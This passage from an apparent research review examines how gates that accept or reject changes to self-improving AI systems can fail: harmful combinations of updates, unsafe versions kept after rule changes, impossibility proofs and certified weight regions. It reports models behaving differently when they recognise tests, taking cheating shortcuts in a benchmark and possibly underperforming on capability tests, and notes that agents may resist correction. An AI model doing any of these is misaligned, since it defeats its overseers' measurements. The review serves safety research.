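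The study covers one kind of harm and four safeguards in each of two environments. Of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered in advance, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. None of the misses reversed a claim, but some matter in practice. For example, the researchers expected the batch veto to protect every loop when each trap had a single safeguard, but it failed to protect five of the six. They also attributed the AppWorld removals to luck only after a different predicted effect had failed to replicate.

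### Safe changes that are unsafe together

Two accepted changes can also create a harm that neither causes alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give the example of an agent whose rules let an authorised group use its bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group while the agent has no bank account in memory. Another adds a bank account while Bob is still outside the group. With both updates, Bob can use the account.

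To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran an agent on the same request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three versions were safe, each update alone preserved task success, and the agent broke a safety rule with both. They then did the same with three updates, requiring every smaller combination to be safe:

| Benchmark | Failures with two updates | Failures with three updates |
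|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few cases |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These figures show that the problem can occur without an attacker, but they don't establish how common it is. The AgentDojo tests all used variants of one refund calculation and a pool of 11 updates, so a few bad combinations could account for most of the 22 failures.

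A gate that tests the complete candidate, with all earlier changes in place, avoids the simplest version of this mistake. It can still miss a combination if no test uses both parts. On AgentDojo, SHE-style whole-harness testing let 6 of the 22 failures through. Tayebati and colleagues similarly retest their agent's entire set of active rules on all its saved cases, but acknowledge that this can't detect damage to behaviour the cases never exercise.

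Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools has

3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300

ways to combine items from two or three of these groups, and one more memory adds 120. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of items likely to interact. When the agent is about to act and all the items in a mapped combination are active, a monitor checks the action first. On AgentDojo it checked about a third of actions and let 2 of the 22 failures through. It added 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 103.9 for checking every action. The monitor judged actions by the benchmark's own definition of a violation, though, and a deployed system would rarely have one that precise.

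### Failures that outlast their repair

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that must check for permission before they act. AI editors tried to make the programs more efficient. One optimisation, which saved each permission decision and checked again only when the permission's version number changed, passed every test. The service then introduced delegated permissions, so a user could lose access because the person who had granted it lost theirs. This didn't change the version number, so the optimised program kept acting without permission.

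In 22 of 48 runs, the search kept an unsafe program until the end, even though its archive always contained a correct one. It was still ranking programs by scores from before the rule change. When Zhang and colleagues had the search rerun the tests on archived programs, it selected a correct program in all 48 runs. Five of those programs still failed on new combinations of events, three by acting without permission.

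Rejecting a candidate can also leave an unsafe incumbent running. In 14 cases, the incumbent and both candidates failed the safety tests. The usual rule kept the incumbent each time, whereas switching to the original program always restored safety. This supports applying the absolute limits to the incumbent too, as the combined rule should.

The version that operators restore also needs fresh tests. Of 72 programs that had most recently passed the old tests, 20 were unsafe after the rule change and another 15 failed in other ways. All the original programs still worked because they checked permission on every request.

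Safety also depends on whether a repair starts from the latest version or the original. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the latest version, compared with one after six rounds of editing the original. Most of the difference came from one weaker editor, so a system with a stronger editor may gain little from editing the original. Editing the original also doesn't prevent failures along the way. In one group of tasks, 63 of the 72 runs that edited the original were unsafe at some point, about as many as the 61 of 72 that edited the latest version. At the end, only 7 of the runs that edited the original were unsafe, compared with 48 of the others. Testing only the final versions would therefore miss most of the unauthorised actions.

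These programs had a known correct original and reliable tests, which a general-purpose agent often lacks. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), when a rule changes, rejecting an update may preserve the obsolete rule, while accepting it may damage abilities that are still valid. Tests after such a change should therefore check both that the agent follows the new rule and that it keeps those abilities.

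### Systems that recognise tests

A safety score also misleads if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the test cases, and its harm rate is r₁ when it does and r₂ when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both cause harm in 1% of jobs they recognise as tests (r₁) and 4% of jobs they don't (r₂). If the incumbent recognises 30% of tests and the candidate 60%, their measured harm rates are 3.1% and 2.2%. The candidate looks safer, although both cause harm in 4% of real jobs where they don't suspect a test. Neither pairing nor a larger test removes this error.

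Recent figures suggest that models' awareness of being tested is affecting their choices more often. Anthropic found that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look safer or less safe.

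A quick outside test by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how this could distort a comparison between versions. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in 57%. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was a benchmark, the rates were 7% and 53%, so the newer model's apparent advantage doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. peralice calls the result very tentative.

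Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, yet they scored 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

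Developers therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount. They can measure how often each version recognises that it is being tested, and treat a large difference as a reason to distrust the comparison. They can also check test results against records of real use, but not for harms too severe to wait for. Capability ceilings have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. For the most serious harms, limits on what the system can access are a better basis for acceptance than its behaviour in tests.

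## What proof can establish and what no gate can guarantee

A proof can cover cases that tests miss, if its premises hold. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, accepts a change to itself only with a proof.

### The Gödel machine's condition

The machine does its ordinary work while a second program searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function u, which is the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life. It may rewrite itself only after deriving from these axioms that

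u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

An improvement passes only if adopting it now is better than continuing to search, because a machine that keeps searching can still adopt the same rewrite later or find a better one. If a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105, but the machine can expect 107 by searching a little longer, it has to keep searching. Any rewrite that passes is therefore the best choice available by the machine's own axioms and utility function.

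Nobody has such axioms for a coding agent. They would have to describe its users, its network and the software it works on well enough to derive an expected reward. Even then, the benefit of most useful edits would be hard to prove. For example, an instruction to run the tests before handing in a patch helps because of how a language model responds to it, and no known method can deduce that response from billions of weights. Because a machine that finds no proof never changes, practical designs use statistical tests instead.

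The condition also protects only what u measures, so designers have to either include safety in u or state it as a separate theorem that every rewrite must satisfy.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

The Gödel machine may also rewrite its proof searcher, so it may have to decide whether to rely on proofs that a later version will find. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows why this is difficult. Suppose a system acts only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. Its next action would be to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

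1. Before it hands over, the system must prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more capable successor will find actions that the system hasn't thought of. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe in T.
3. It therefore needs to prove in T, for every action, that "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".
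4. Löb's theorem applies to any theory with enough arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T already proves S.
5. The system can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that T already proves safe. If it could do so for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The system can often trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, because T can prove that whatever the weaker theory proves about safety is true. But that successor's own successor must use a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses partial solutions to this problem but no complete one.

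The obstacle matters much less when people run the gate from outside the system. They choose one proof checker to trust and use it to check the proof submitted with each candidate, so the checker never has to prove its own reliability. The problem returns if the system is allowed to replace the checker. Wu and colleagues avoid this by keeping their verification layer where the system can't change it.

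### Whether an agent keeps its goals

A gate would have less to do if capable agents protected their own goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when they would. The answer depends on how an agent values its future:

| The agent judges the future by | When it can rewrite its goals, it |
|---|---|
| The goals it will have then | Has a reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy |
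| Its present goals, without foreseeing how its actions will change it | May change its goals by accident |
| Its present goals, and it foresees how its changed self will act | Makes no change that its present goals count as a loss |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the last kind of agent, the ability to self-modify is harmless when judged by the agent's original goals. This is reassuring only if those goals were right. An agent with a mistaken goal would protect that goal too, and so have reason to resist correction.

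The proof also assumes an agent that always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption. If an agent sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, that action may be a self-modification that makes its later choices worse, and the loss can grow exponentially. Slightly wrong values, a slightly wrong model of the world or a wrong discount rate also cause losses, but in the paper's model these don't grow over time. Real agents constantly choose slightly worse actions, so an agent's interest in keeping its goals can't replace an outside gate.

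### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program, including one used as an outside gate, can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The gate V is any program that always finishes with a verdict. Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now construct a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

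- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement.

The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code like this. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, unless every program gets the same score.

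Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general method for deciding what programs do. They add a concrete candidate that defeats the gate. They also show that no gate can always succeed at the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals when there is one. They provide a version of the main proofs that a computer can check.

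Making the gate random doesn't help. If a random gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, a program could work out the gate's exact chance of accepting each one and use that to build the perfect gate the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder for a proposer to construct, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though people make mistakes for other reasons.

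#### Gates that reject some good changes

The theorem rules out only a gate that is guaranteed both to reject every bad change and to accept every good one. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and a more useful one can accept only candidates that come with a valid proof that they have the required property. If the proof system is sound, such a gate is also *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that lacks the property, but it rejects some good candidates.

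For a property such as "never deletes a file without permission, whatever the input", infinitely many candidates are safe but have no proof of it. A program could list every valid proof, and so every candidate that has one. But no program can list all the candidates with the property and no others, because no finite number of runs can confirm "never". The two lists must therefore differ. Moser and colleagues make the same argument for their own score. In practice this may matter little, because a proposer can often write a different version that does the same job and is easier to prove safe.

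#### What a time limit changes

The contradiction disappears if the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and scores only what happens in that time. The gate takes longer than T steps to run, so q can't finish running it within the limit and scores 0. For a finite list of proposals, the gate can run them all and compute every time-limited score correctly. Gates that run a fixed number of tests with a timeout work this way.

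The guarantee then covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the real one falls. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, the first version solves all its tasks, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and makes the system fail another completely. With ten tasks, five updates have this effect:

| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved at all |
|---|---|---|
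| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes a gate that makes no errors, and nobody is trying to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. The same applies to harms that take longer to appear than the test lasts.

### A broader claim of impossibility

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the much stronger claim that a program can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. If that were true, no automatic gate could guarantee the lasting safety of a system that keeps improving.

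Gumbau Mezquita's central theorem concerns a fixed update rule that turns each version of a system into the next. If the rule turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one, then by Rice's theorem no program can decide, for every possible version, whether the update leaves that version's safety status unchanged.

That assumption excludes the systems a sound gate is meant to produce. If the gate accepts only candidates with a proof of safety and otherwise keeps the current version, no update turns a safe version into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Such a system can still change indefinitely. For example, an agent could gain a new lookup tool every day while a proof covers the permission check that all its tools go through.

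Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no program can predict whether a version already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. An example in the preprint contradicts that conclusion. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the update removes its answers to every input except 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so a program that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No program can decide in this example whether the *current* version is safe.

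The preprint also argues that using AI systems to supervise one another never produces a certificate, because every supervisor needs its own supervisor. But the argument assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself under a harmful update rule, so it doesn't cover a fixed proof checker.

If a verifier checks only a system's answers to a finite list of inputs, and the list is known in advance, some possible system will behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. Such a system is an extreme case of one that recognises tests, so this result supports the advice to freeze a candidate before drawing fresh cases. It doesn't rule out verifiers that analyse the code, or statistical claims that state their chance of error.

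### Eighty-seven good changes in a million

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates a limit on how many good changes a gate can accept when it judges changes by measured features. If a system proposes a million changes, a risk budget of 1 means that the gate would accept one of them on average if all were unsafe. With that budget, the gate would accept at most about 87 if all million were good.

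The calculation treats the gate's evidence about each change as a single number, such as a test score. Scores for good and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of the same width, and the average good change scores one standard deviation higher. For only one unsafe change in a million to pass, the pass mark has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the good average, so about 87 good changes in a million pass.

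#### The bound on a single decision

A more general bound doesn't need bell curves. Let A be the set of results that the gate accepts, g the share of good changes it accepts, and δ the share of unsafe ones. For each result x, let L(x) be how many times likelier x is from a good change than from an unsafe one. Then g is the average of L over unsafe changes, counting only results in A:

g = ∫_A L dP₋,

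where P₋ is the distribution of results from unsafe changes. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any a > 1

g ≤ (∫ L^a dP₋)^(1/a) × δ^(1 − 1/a) = C × δ^β,

with β = 1 − 1/a. The constant C depends on how much the two distributions overlap, but not on the gate. As δ shrinks towards zero, g therefore has to shrink too.

For the two bell curves and a = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. With δ at one in a million, g is at most 0.000272, or 272 good changes in a million. The exact calculation above gives a tighter limit of 87 in a million.

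The bound also shows when a finite error budget stops a system from improving. If the error rate at the nth attempt falls like 1/n^p, with p greater than 1, the limit on g falls like 1/n^(pβ). If the overlap allows a value of a for which pβ exceeds 1, as it does for bell curves, the limits add up to a finite total, so the gate accepts only a finite number of good changes on average, however long it runs. Under Wu and colleagues' rule for dividing the budget among attempts, the error rate falls like 1/n². With a total budget of 5% and the same two bell curves, a gate using this rule would accept only about 0.6 good changes on average, even if it ran forever and every proposal were good.

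Some slower schedules avoid this, including one in which the error rate falls like 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges the exception but points out that the number of accepted changes still grows very slowly.

#### When evidence can grow

All these results assume that the gate has the same amount of evidence about every change. The figure of 87 depends heavily on the distance between the two averages:

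| Distance in standard deviations | Good changes accepted in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | About 1.6 |
| 1 | About 87 |
| 4 | About 226,000 |
| 4.75 | About 500,000 |

If the overlap comes only from sampling error, the distance grows with the square root of the number of test cases. Sixteen times as many cases would raise it from 1 to 4, and about 23 times as many would let the gate accept half of the good changes. The number of cases needed for a given power only about doubles between the first attempt in a series and the 40th, as the section on long series showed.

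Adding cases helps less when the overlap has other causes, such as unsafe changes that are only slightly worse than acceptable ones, or harms that never occur in the kind of test the gate runs. The bound is a serious problem for a gate that checks only superficial features of a change, but much less serious for one that can keep testing.

Experiments in a second single-author preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), fit this reading. The preprint reports that 18 classifiers all failed to separate safe from unsafe changes to a small robot controller when judging by the controller's weights or summaries of them. In three further simulated robots, safe and unsafe changes were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart.

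When two other gates could fully simulate each changed controller, they accepted no unsafe changes in 200 steps and accepted 37 and 78 good ones. Scrivens dismisses this approach as too computationally demanding, because the gates in effect run the complete safety check. In a similar setup, though, that check took 410 milliseconds, so a million checks would take less than five days. No complete check exists for a general-purpose agent, and the effort of gathering more evidence is a much stronger objection there.

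### Certified regions

Scrivens recommends replacing classification with verification. The simplest version, a *ball verifier*, proves that every controller close enough to a known safe one is also safe.

Suppose a robot with weights θ₀ never comes closer than a distance m to an obstacle on a fixed set of routes. Let L be a number such that changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. (This L, called a Lipschitz constant, has nothing to do with the likelihood ratio above.) Any weights θ that satisfy

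‖θ − θ₀‖ < m / L

then move the path by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved. In one simulation, m was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, which gave a radius of about 0.0073. A check took 0.01 milliseconds.

Scrivens reports provable bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but the radius at that size was about 300 times smaller than at 84 weights. To move beyond one ball, the system can make changes inside it, run the full safety check on the result and draw a new ball around that result. Using ten balls in a row raised the first robot's performance by about 10%, but in the detailed run its safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050.

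#### The comparison with classifiers

Scrivens contrasts the 87 changes that a classifier accepts with about 500,000 for a ball verifier, but the changes given to the two gates differ greatly in size. The verifier accepts half of the proposals only if they are small enough for its ball. In the first robot simulation, this meant making them about 30 times smaller than the changes given to the classifiers. Scrivens estimates that the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of the original size.

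The distinction between classifying and verifying is also less sharp than it seems. The bound assumes that no set of results is possible for good changes but impossible for unsafe ones. A ball containing only safe controllers is such a set, so the assumption fails once a gate can measure the distance to θ₀. A classifier with that measurement and a valid radius could make the same decisions as the verifier. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing m and L, two facts about the system that the other classifiers lack.

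#### Boxes around the weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify regions for a wider range of tasks. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy at recognising hate speech.
2. Give each weight a range around its present value. Together the ranges form a box.
3. Pass the ranges through the network to calculate a limit on how badly any model in the box could do on each test case. This takes at most about four times as much computing as running the network normally.
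4. Make the box as large as possible while the worst case still meets the requirement.
5. Train the model on anything, by any method. If a weight leaves its range, move it back to the nearest edge.

The calculation in step 3 covers every model in the box, but only on the test cases. To extend the claim to new cases from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a statistical correction. With N independent cases and a 5% chance of error, the worst-case accuracy has to exceed the minimum by

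√(ln 20 / (2N)).

With 1,000 cases this is about 3.9 percentage points.

This correction applies once per box, however many updates follow, so a thousand updates use no more of the error budget than one. A gate that tests each candidate separately lacks this advantage. But the system can improve only within the box, and every new box needs its own share of the budget.

The ranges also become too cautious in deep networks, because the possible errors grow from layer to layer, so the early layers can hardly change. In an experiment with ResNet18, an image-recognition network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the whole network on the first task and only its final layer afterwards.

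#### How far the guarantees reach

The table compares the properties and sizes covered so far:

| System | What may change | Property | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot controllers | Up to 17,408 weights | Avoids obstacles on a fixed set of routes | Provable, according to Scrivens |
| GPT-2, a small language model | 147,456 added weights | Prediction error (perplexity) stays below twice its level after fine-tuning | Depends on an estimate of L |
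| Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model | About 1.26 million added weights | Passes a check with 10 or 50 adversarial prompts | Depends on an estimate of L |
| Small digit-recognition network | All three layers | Accuracy on earlier digits | Proved for the test cases, with a stated chance of error beyond them |
| ResNet18 | Final layer only | Accuracy on earlier images | The same |

If the estimate of L is too low, the ball may contain unsafe versions. Scrivens measures how much sample changes affect the system and multiplies the largest effect by a safety factor, but an untested change could have a larger effect. In one robot experiment with added obstacles, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks, although the gate was supposed to produce none.

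For GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the ball is in the right place.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are weaker still as evidence of safety. During 200 training steps, the ball accepted 158 changes without running the safety prompts, and the model passed all 42 of the 10-prompt checks that the other steps required. In a second run with 50-prompt checks, the model failed 20 of 49, and the final model was below the required standard. Scrivens presents the second run as evidence that the method works with any safety check, because the ball accepted a similar share of steps. But a similar acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted models were safe.

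These methods suit properties that a formula can calculate from the system's outputs, such as accuracy and distance from an obstacle. Nobody has a comparable formula for deception or most of the harms a general-purpose agent could cause. A model checker is a better tool for simpler properties of software, such as whether every action passes through a permission check.

A certificate for the weights also depends on the rest of the system staying the same. Harness edits don't change the weights, so a gate that only checked whether the weights were still inside a certified region would accept those edits untested.
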